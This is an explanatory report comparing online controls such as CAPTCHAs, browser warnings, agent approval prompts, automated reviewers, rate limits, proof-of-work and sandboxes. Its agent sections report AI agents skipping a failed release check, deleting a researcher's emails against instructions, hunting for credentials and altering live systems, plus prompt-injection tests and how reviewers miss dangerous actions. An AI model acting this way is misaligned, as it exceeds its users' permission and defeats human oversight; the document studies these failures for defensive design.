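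A genuine CAPTCHA has no reason to ask anyone to run a command on their computer, so people could protect themselves by refusing any that does. But many people don't know what a command is, or wouldn't recognise that they were running one. The rule also gets harder to teach as genuine checks become stranger. Google now asks some visitors to scan a code with their phone, and is testing a check in which they wave at a camera. After seeing checks like these, people may not be suspicious of one that asks them to run a command.

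A site that introduces a new puzzle every few weeks to keep ahead of AI agents also teaches its visitors to follow unfamiliar instructions from a web page, a drawback that pass rates don't measure. Visitors get less practice at this on a site that rarely challenges anyone.

### Frequency, relevance and effort

Browsers can show fewer warnings by remembering people's decisions, but a mistaken decision then lasts longer. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) tested six ways of doing this in Chrome, using 1.6 million certificate warnings. When someone ignored a warning, Chrome remembered the choice for a set time before asking again.

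| Chrome remembers the choice | Warnings heeded | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarts | 56% | 16% |
| For one day | 63% | 16% |
| For three days | 67% | 17% |
| For one week | 70% | 21% |
| For one month | 74% | 26% |
| For three months | 75% | 26% |

The last column shows how often people who had ignored a warning heeded it when Chrome showed it again. Weinberger and Felt treat this as a rough sign of regret. Google chose one week, which raised the share of heeded warnings by 14 points and the rate in the last column by only 5.

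These results show that Chrome could drop many unnecessary warnings without a large increase in regret. They don't prove that people paid more attention when they saw fewer warnings. Remembering a choice removes repeat warnings that people would mostly have ignored again, so the percentage they heed goes up even if nobody behaves differently. Weinberger and Felt hope that people will come to trust the remaining warnings, but the experiment can't confirm this.

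How people respond to warnings depends on how often the warnings are wrong, as well as how often they appear. Psychologists have long known that people respond less to an alarm after it has been wrong. In both browsers, people heeded most malware and phishing warnings, which are almost always right. They were more likely to ignore certificate warnings, which are often wrong. This is only weak evidence that false alarms made the difference, because the warnings also looked different and described different dangers.

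Comparing the problems that trigger Chrome's certificate warning gives better evidence, because the warning's design was the same for all of them. The most common problem was a certificate from an issuer that the browser didn't trust, and people heeded only 18% of those warnings. They heeded 43% of warnings about expired certificates, which were about a third as common, and took longer to decide on them. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue. They also suggest that an expired certificate may come as a surprise on a site that worked last week, whereas a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning every time. Either way, people seem to respond more to a warning when it contains new information.

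Making a warning harder to dismiss is a less dependable solution. In 2013, Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users once, yet Chrome users did so more often. About 85% of people who reached the last step of Firefox's three-click certificate warning went ahead. Akhawe and Felt think people may make one decision and then click as many times as it takes. But Felt and colleagues report that extra steps help somewhat, by 2 to 15 percentage points depending on how complicated the steps are.

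An extra click takes effort but doesn't require an employee to learn or check anything. With number matching, the effort includes finding the number on the login screen. An employee with no login screen open has good reason to wonder who is trying to log in.

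## Do confirmation and approval prompts work when an agent is acting?

A website or program that an agent is operating may show a confirmation prompt, which the agent can answer itself. The prompt is useless if no person sees it. An agent may also use an approval prompt to ask its user for permission to take a particular action. People approve nearly all of these prompts, and in a test with 1,053 people, most approved one that was clearly dangerous.

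### When the agent answers the prompt

A confirmation prompt such as "Delete 214 files?" is meant to catch a person's slip. An agent that gets the prompt has already chosen deletion as a step towards its goal, so it may click "Yes" even if the user knows nothing about the files. If the agent works through the user's own account, the program's records may not show whether a person or an agent confirmed.

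Making the prompt more demanding brings back the overlap problem. Some programs make people type the name of whatever they are about to delete, which slows down anyone clicking out of habit. An agent can type the name easily, while someone with a tremor or dyslexia may need several tries.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a similar failure, adapted from the company's internal incident log. An agent was releasing software when an automatic check failed, so it tried again with an option that skips the check. Designers include such options because they trust people to know when there is a good reason to override a check, but in this case no person had made that judgement.

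A more public incident shows that telling an agent to ask first isn't enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. The instruction was only text that the agent could ignore. A dependable pause needs separate software that holds the action back until a person answers.

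### Handing the decision back to a person

An agent can instead stop and give the user control. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud service in which an agent and a person can operate the same remote computer. The agent works alone until it reaches a step such as a login page, where the person takes over the screen, types the password and hands control back. The agent doesn't have the password, so it can't log in without the person, however capable it is. But after the login it can do whatever the account allows, so the handover shows that the person agreed to the session, not to each action in it.

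An agent can also pause before particular actions. OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, asked its user before steps such as placing an order, according to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). Something has to decide which actions need approval. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research prototype from Microsoft, an AI model decides. Its instructions are to require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, and whenever it is unsure. If the model wrongly decides that an action doesn't need approval, the agent goes ahead without asking the user.

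A website can instead send the approval prompt to a device that the agent doesn't control. European payment rules already require something similar for many online payments. The customer sees the payee and the amount, often in a banking app on their phone, and the approval is valid only for that payee and amount. If an agent changed either afterwards, the approval would no longer apply.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to agents' approval prompts. Their system takes the action's details from a record of what the software is about to do, because the agent's description could be wrong. If the details change after the person approves, the system checks again.

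A separate channel for approvals only helps if the agent can't answer on it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype, built by an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, that sent an agent's sensitive actions to the messaging service Slack for a person to review. An agent that could operate the engineer's Slack account might be able to approve its own request. A phone is usually harder for the agent to reach, but not everyone has a suitable one, and people soon stop paying attention to frequent requests.

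### What users approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with "auto mode" on most of its plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Users can still switch back to the prompts. Anthropic published its evidence for the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

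Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. But they rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts.

To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

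| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

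Many Claude Code users had already avoided the prompts by creating standing permissions, rules that approve a type of action in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as letting the agent run any Python program, but it doesn't specify whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

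At some point, 62% of users had turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Without automated review, these users' agents would often have acted with no review.

### How strong is Anthropic's evidence?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Vorwerck reports on the company's site that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and an agent that stops less often can do more paid work.

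The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because people can reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as that it solves the wrong problem or that they have thought of a better one.

The tester study avoids this problem, since everyone should have rejected the planted command. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A developer whose own files were at risk might check the command more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

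Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode rejected in this study. But in the March evaluation, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work, so its 89% in this study is unlikely to come from blocking commands indiscriminately.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the research on habituation. It could also partly reflect which testers were left, because those who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner. We can't separate the two explanations unless the researchers timed the planted command at random.

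Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

These weaknesses make the exact figures doubtful, but they probably don't reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands. Even if real developers were four times as attentive as the testers, they would stop only 54% of those commands.

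*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, also suggests that inattention is common. In the survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Code review can't make up for this, because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the finished code. The survey relies on what developers remember and admit, and skimming a request can be reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless. Still, 21% said they often approved access to secrets or other sensitive files without close review.

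### What automated review misses

Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about those more carefully. In the March evaluation, this second step cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

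The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The reviewer had to infer the user's intent from a few words. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that users review changes to those systems themselves.

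An independent test in April found the same weakness. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code tasks that were deliberately vague about how far it should go. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because it doesn't review some kinds of action at all. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and had a false alarm rate of 31.9%. Ji and colleagues point out that this workload is very different from the everyday use Anthropic measured, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. But the 89% figure is for plainly dangerous commands. When the instructions are vague, an attentive user has an advantage over any automated reviewer because the user knows what they meant.

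Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which text an agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with approval prompts turned off and no reviewer, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

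The same test included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own automated reviewer. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer on, so the reviewer seems to have helped a lot here. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extensions. OpenAI updated its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

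Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, wanted more independent confirmation of the zero in the commissioned test. Later that month, a security researcher demonstrated an attack on auto mode that succeeded in three or four of every five runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The samples were tiny and the commissioned test didn't include this attack, so both results can be correct. Together they show that a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence about new ones.

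Some of the misses happen because a command's text doesn't show what it will do. The same command to tidy and rebuild a project might delete temporary files in one folder and the only copy of the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated environment, lists what changed, and undoes the changes if it blocks the command.

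They tested it on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool, each paired with a harmless version of the same task. When their reviewer had only the conversation and the command, it wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous ones. When it could also see the command's effects, these figures fell to 1% and 7.8%. With Claude Code's auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, but the researchers had replaced its usual reviewing model with one from OpenAI, so this isn't the rate for the product as sold. They also designed these tasks around the problem their method solves. On a broader set of 682 tasks made by others, the gap was smaller, with harm in 6.7% of tasks for their reviewer and 14.8% for auto mode.

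### Can a better prompt help?

People have the same difficulty with commands that don't reveal their effects. Even a careful user can't tell what is inside a script from its name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, an approval prompt had shown the command but not what it would do to the files.

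Several steps that each look innocent can also add up to a harmful result. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Text in a supplier's note tricks the agent into copying the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks the user to approve sending that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the prompt shows where the contents came from.

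They tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, each of whom saw only one type and made 12 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
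| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information seems to have helped. Arranging the facts better may have helped too, but with 20 people per prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

Even with the short description, people rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, and nobody had to make more than 12 decisions. In real use, dangerous requests are rare and prompts are frequent, so people have much less reason to stay alert.

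Participants also rated the fuller prompts as considerably more work, and they would be even harder for someone with low vision or someone reading in a second language. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes. A site or agent can reasonably require this much attention only for important, infrequent decisions.

Even careful checking can miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more faults in some tasks than in others.

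Watching an agent also changes what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missed actions as a result.

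### Setting rules in advance

Users could avoid most prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed actions that looked safe and passed the rest to the person. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

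| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18 |
| AI model passes on doubtful actions | 54% | 10 |
| Rules set in advance | 40% | 11 |

The rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 did so automatically. Yet these participants felt as much in control as the others.

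The AI model correctly passed all seven unrequested actions to the people in its group, but those people approved the actions 46% of the time. Automated review that leaves the decision to the user can't stop an action the user approves.

People may still want some actions they didn't request, though. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and someone offered a lounge pass may decide they want it. A simulation also puts nobody's money or privacy at risk. The experiment shows that people let agents go beyond their instructions, but not how often they would regret it.

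Many agents can also turn a past approval into a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. If someone has approved the same request 30 times without reading it, a rule based on those approvals would let the agent keep taking an action that the person never reviewed. The paper also recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, so that the agent doesn't try to reach the same result in another way.

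### Novices and experts

Experts can understand a technical prompt better, but they don't necessarily read it. In an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers more careful with prompts. In Wu and Wermke's survey, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving most types of action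 without close review more often than other developers.

Experts may be relying on a different kind of oversight. In the same survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. This works when an agent goes wrong gradually, but it is less useful against a command that deletes a database in a second.

Some experts save their attention for the actions that matter most. One engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he goes back to checking each action by hand when an agent is working on live systems. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so they may be unusually careful. A novice would find it harder to focus their attention this way, because it requires knowing which actions are dangerous before they happen.

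These studies don't show whether novices or experts are better at catching a dangerous request, because the two groups did different tasks. Yan's participants refused more than half of the unrequested actions when they had to approve each one, while Anthropic's professional testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands. But Yan used only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language.

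### From programming to everyday tasks

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company noted that its published data covered only Claude Code, so we can't use the 89% figure to predict how well automated review will work on someone's email, calendar or shopping.

Everyday actions may be harder to judge than commands. A reviewer can often recognise that a command would erase a disk, but whether an email is a mistake may depend on a friendship or an office quarrel that the reviewer doesn't know about. One enthusiastic user of auto mode, a manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, has set it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

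After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the user may have seen no prompts for hours. They may pay more attention to a rare prompt than to the hundredth of the day, but they will have had less practice judging the agent's actions and may not remember what it was working on.

Automated review could especially help people who find prompts difficult, because they wouldn't have to see a dialogue box, understand a technical command or answer before a session times out. But if the reviewer wrongly blocks an action, someone who can easily do the task by hand loses a minute, while someone who relies on the agent to use the website may have no other way to finish.

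## Which controls work without outwitting the agent?

Some online controls apply equally to any person or agent, however capable. They charge for an action, limit how often it can happen, slow it down or reduce the damage it can do. For example, a more capable agent is no better at getting round a limit of two tickets per customer, unless it can pose as several customers. These controls can still exclude people, but usually because they lack money, equipment or time.

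### A CAPTCHA as a price

Businesses have long sold CAPTCHA answers typed in by low-paid workers. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied eight of these services. The services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 puzzles and typically returned an answer in 14 seconds. All but one got 86–89% of the puzzles right. Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007 to about $0.75, or roughly 20 cents an hour at 14 seconds a puzzle.

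When a worker solves the puzzle, the CAPTCHA has correctly detected a human, but that human isn't the visitor. Motoyama and colleagues therefore argued that a CAPTCHA is better understood as a price. It reduces an attacker's profit by the cost of an answer, and it succeeds if the attack no longer pays. In their example, a spammer earns about $0.00001 per message and pays $0.001 to get past the CAPTCHA on a new email account. The account breaks even after 100 messages, so the spammer loses money if the provider closes it sooner. (They warn that the earnings figure comes from a single study of a different kind of spam.)

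The price has barely changed. In *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues found that services charge about $1 to $4 to solve 1,000 modern CAPTCHAs, including those based on behaviour. In 92 days they recorded 425,257 attacks on 1,417 sites. About 60% were aimed at Twitter, mostly to create fake accounts. Others targeted the government websites of 20 US states and a site in China for booking Spanish visa appointments. These counts come from only two services, so the total must be higher.

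This market limits what any puzzle can cost an agent's operator. Even if a designer finds a puzzle that no AI model can solve, the operator can pay a person less than half a cent to solve it. An honest visitor whose time is worth $9 an hour loses 5 cents' worth of time on a 20-second puzzle, at least 12 times what the operator pays.

### Phone numbers, fees and deposits

A site can make fake accounts more expensive by asking for something scarcer than a CAPTCHA answer, such as a phone number that can receive a code by text message. Sellers offer phone verifications too, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what they charge. In the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The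 British price is at least 25 times that of a CAPTCHA answer. Purchases can also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Both also affect honest people. Someone without ID may be unable to get a number. Someone with little money pays full price for a SIM card they use on a handful of sites, while a seller can spread the cost of one card across hundreds of platforms.

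A site could charge money. *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, a commentary from Princeton's CITP, suggests that most people in the developed world would happily pay the $0.002 that a CAPTCHA answer then cost if it meant never seeing a CAPTCHA again. It leaves open whether such a small fee would deter enough bad behaviour.

A refundable deposit can be much larger than a fee because honest visitors get it back. With a $5 deposit, an attacker who wants 10,000 accounts has to put up $50,000 and loses it if the site catches them. But honest visitors need a way to pay and $5 to spare until it is refunded, and those the site wrongly accuses lose their money as well as their access.

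### Making the visitor's computer work

Proof-of-work requires computing effort from visitors instead of money. In hashcash, the visitor's computer adds a number to a piece of text and runs both through a formula that produces a random-looking string of ones and zeros. The computer tries new numbers until the string starts with enough zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average work, but the site can check the answer with one calculation. The same idea can protect a server from a flood of connections. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains that the server sets aside resources for a visitor only after receiving a valid solution.

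Proof-of-work requires nothing of the person and collects no personal data, as *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) points out. It is most useful against crawlers, which have to do extra computation for every page they copy. Anubis, a free program that adds proof-of-work to websites, had nearly 200,000 downloads by July 2025, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. UNESCO and the GNOME software project both use it. The download count shows that site owners want such a tool but doesn't measure how well it works, and Anubis's own documentation recommends combining it with stronger checks.

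It is hard to set an amount of computing work that stops attackers but not everyone else. Laurie and Clayton estimated in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that email spam would become unprofitable if each of a spammer's computers could send only 2,000 messages a day, which means about 43 seconds of work per message. That limit was far above the 60 or so legitimate emails an average computer sent each day, but spammers would buy fast machines and could also steal computing time from other people's. If they controlled a million infected computers, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would take nearly six minutes of work per message.

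Laurie and Clayton looked at how much email about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider had sent. The daily limits would have stopped about 0.6% to 1.6% of them. But many people switch on a computer only shortly before they send email, while a spammer's machine runs all day. Hourly limits would have inconvenienced 5% to 13% of customers. The email figures are now very old, but attackers can still use faster or stolen machines.

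Proof-of-work puzzles burden people with slow devices most, a problem that *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work* also raises. Suppose an attacker rents a processor for 4 cents an hour, and an old phone runs at a tenth of the processor's speed (both figures are invented). A puzzle that costs the attacker a tenth of a cent, about the price of the cheapest CAPTCHA answers, would take 90 seconds on the rented processor and 15 minutes on the phone.

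Puzzles that depend on memory speed instead of processor speed narrow this gap, because memory speeds vary less between devices. Laurie and Clayton cite a design in which the slowest machine took only four times as long as the fastest. That would cut the phone's 15 minutes to six, still far too long to wait for a web page. In September 2026 Anubis's developer announced a memory-based option for its next version (Iaso, in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*).

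*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes making agents solve puzzles that require reasoning, since running an AI model costs money for every word it generates. Each puzzle is a list of general-knowledge clues, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. Solving a set took up to 9.2 times as much computing as creating it. But in a test on a real website, an agent solved every puzzle in two to five minutes, while people took 11 minutes and solved only some of them.

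For an ordinary site, this is the worst case of the overlap problem. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting people log in or use device attestation instead of solving the puzzles. The puzzles could then suit a service meant mainly for programs, but a person with neither an account nor an approved device would be locked out.

### Limits on how much each visitor can do

A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, and a quota caps the total. Neither depends on whether the visitor is human, but the site must recognise when two requests come from the same visitor.

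An attacker can make rate limits hard to enforce by appearing to be many visitors. Pope, in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, reports that Cloudflare sees attackers spread their requests over so many internet addresses that no single address reaches the limit. If a site allows five login attempts an hour from each address, someone with 10,000 addresses can make 50,000 attempts an hour. Cutting the limit to one still allows 10,000, but a school whose pupils share an address then gets only one attempt an hour for all of them.

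The less it costs to pose as a new visitor, the weaker a per-visitor limit is. If a site allows one account per phone number, 10,000 fake accounts would cost about $1,000 at the average British price and $49,300 at the average Japanese price. If the site identifies visitors by browser cookie, posing as new ones costs almost nothing, because anyone can delete a cookie.

A site can cap the total number of requests it answers without identifying anyone. A library catalogue that answers at most 1,000 searches a minute won't collapse under heavy traffic. But an attacker who sends 100,000 searches a minute will use up most of that capacity, so readers will hardly be able to use the catalogue even though it stays online.

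### Delays and actions people can undo

A mandatory delay can work against even a very capable agent, because the agent can't make time pass faster. For example, a bank can hold the first payment to a new recipient for 24 hours and tell the customer about it through a separate channel, which gives the customer time to cancel. But the delay hurts someone who has to pay a deposit today to keep a flat, and it achieves nothing if nobody reads the message.

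If PyPI had held packages from new accounts for a few hours, it might have spotted the malicious one from Claude Mythos 5 before anyone installed it. The wait would also have delayed honest newcomers, including anyone trying to release an urgent security fix.

Delays slow an attacker down but don't limit how much they can do at once. An attacker who opens 10,000 accounts at the same time, each with a one-day wait, can use them all after one day, so a site that needs to restrict the number of accounts also needs a cap on how many can be opened.

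Making an action reversible interrupts people less, because the action happens straight away and they can undo it later. Programmers keep a record of every change to a project, and Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without automated review, since the user can inspect those edits afterwards. This protection works only if the agent cannot erase the record. Some actions cannot be undone, such as emailing a medical report to a stranger.

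### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a program can work without reaching anything outside. Narrow permissions similarly limit what an agent can do with individual tools and accounts, such as letting it read a calendar but not change it. Neither control requires anyone to judge what the agent is trying to do.

Anthropic's internal incident log includes one agent that uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster and another that tried to alter a live database. In a third case, an agent that couldn't log in to a service started searching through files for other credentials. An agent without a password for the live database can't alter it, whether it has misunderstood the request or an attacker has hijacked it, and searching for passwords won't help if nobody has left any within its reach.

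These controls don't shut out less capable people, but someone has to set them up. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Narrow rules take less work. When a user switches on auto mode, Claude Code keeps narrow rules, such as permission to format code, but suspends any it recognises as broad enough to let the agent run anything.

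A sandbox can also have a hole, like the unnoticed internet connection in Claude Mythos 5's exercise. Before relying on a sandbox, the people running it need to try to reach the outside world from inside.

Even a well-made sandbox can't prevent harm that the task itself makes possible. An agent that orders groceries has to be able to spend money, so it can spend it on the wrong things. A spending cap of $80 a week limits the loss. But a customer who relies on the agent to shop needs an easy way to raise the cap before a holiday, or the cap will lock them out of buying what they need.

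### Checks that appear only when needed

Most visitors to most sites do nothing risky, so a site can save its expensive checks for the few who might. Motoyama and colleagues worked out when to introduce a check, using spam as an example. Their attacker breaks even after 100 messages, so the provider can let everyone send a few dozen without one and then, before the hundredth, ask for a phone check that most people would never see.

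They found that popular sites were already doing something like this in 2010. Google asked for a text-message code only after a trigger, such as several sign-ups from one internet address. Gmail accounts, which had typically cost $8 per 1,000, became hard to buy at any price, although this evidence was anecdotal. Sellers have since adapted, and the Cambridge index puts verifications for several large platforms at around 10 cents each, still more than the 0.8 cents an old Gmail account cost.

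Removing a check from the start of a process can also bring in more people. In a case study cited by the United Nations University, the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after the form's owner replaced a CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection, though some of the additional sign-ups may have been bots that the CAPTCHA would have stopped.

A site can trigger an extra check based on either what visitors do or how suspicious they look. Anubis's new option lets a site's owner reserve the harder puzzle for visitors with a moderate suspicion score. This spares most people, but someone whose screen reader or privacy tool makes them look unusual will get the extra check repeatedly. A trigger based on the action, such as a transfer over $500 or a third new account, treats these people like everyone else. Attackers can stay below any threshold they discover, so it has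 to be low enough that many small actions don't add up to a profitable attack.

### Help for people the site wrongly refuses

Any of these controls will sometimes refuse a legitimate user, who then needs another way in. Attackers can try that route too, and they will choose whichever is weakest. Laurie and Clayton expected that a proof-of-work scheme with enough exemptions to be fair would be complex and fragile.

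A staffed phone line helps a blind person who can't solve a puzzle, but a deaf person needs a text version. An impostor can talk a clerk into approving them, and AI can now produce a convincing voice, but each call takes several minutes of a clerk's time, so an attacker can't easily get thousands of accounts this way. The clerk should be able to open one account for one caller without switching off the check for anyone else. An attacker could still jam the line with calls, which would harm the people who need it.

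A counter where people apply in person stops software almost completely, but it is no use to someone who can't leave home or who works during its opening hours. They could send a relative, but then the clerk has to decide whether the relative has permission.

Staff to answer the phone are expensive, but a site may not need many. If it wrongly refuses 1,000 people a month and each makes a ten-minute call, the calls take about 167 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The page that refuses someone has to display the phone number prominently.

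### Signing up for a council account

Suppose about 200 residents a day open an online account with their city council to book appointments at its offices. A reseller wants 10,000 accounts so it can book the best appointments and sell them. The council is choosing between a puzzle, a credential based on official ID, and a limit of three new accounts a day from each internet address.

| Control | Who it stops | Who it excludes | Damage that remains |
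|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Simple programs and weaker agents | Residents who can't see, hear or do the puzzle | Nearly all 10,000 accounts, for $10–40 in paid answers |
| Credential | Nearly all bulk sign-ups | Residents without the right papers or phone | Some bought or borrowed identities |
| Limit per address | Anyone with only a few addresses | The fourth person to sign up at a library or hostel | Three new accounts a day for each address the reseller controls |

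The puzzle is the worst choice for this council, because it turns away disabled residents and barely costs the reseller anything.

The credential stops far more fake accounts. Even at black-market prices, 10,000 credentials could cost the reseller $300,000. The credential wouldn't end the trade, since DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* reports that a seller was offering TikTok accounts described as identity-verified under China's rules. It would also exclude many residents. If 3% couldn't get a credential, the council would turn away six people a day, or about 2,200 a year, and they may be among those who most need an appointment.

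With the limit, a reseller who controls 100 addresses needs 34 days to open 10,000 accounts. This gives staff time to notice, but an attacker with thousands of addresses would need only a day or two. A citywide cap of 300 new accounts a day would hold the total down, but it could shut out most residents. If the reseller sent 10,000 requests in one day and the council chose among all requests at random, each resident would have about a 3% chance of getting an account that day.

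The council would do better to combine the limit per address with rules that make a fake account less valuable. It could allow one booking per account, fix the name on each booking and ask for that name at the desk, so the reseller can't transfer the appointment to a buyer. The reseller could still fill the calendar with bookings that nobody keeps. The council could therefore reserve a third of its appointments for people who phone or walk in, which would also help anyone the website has refused.

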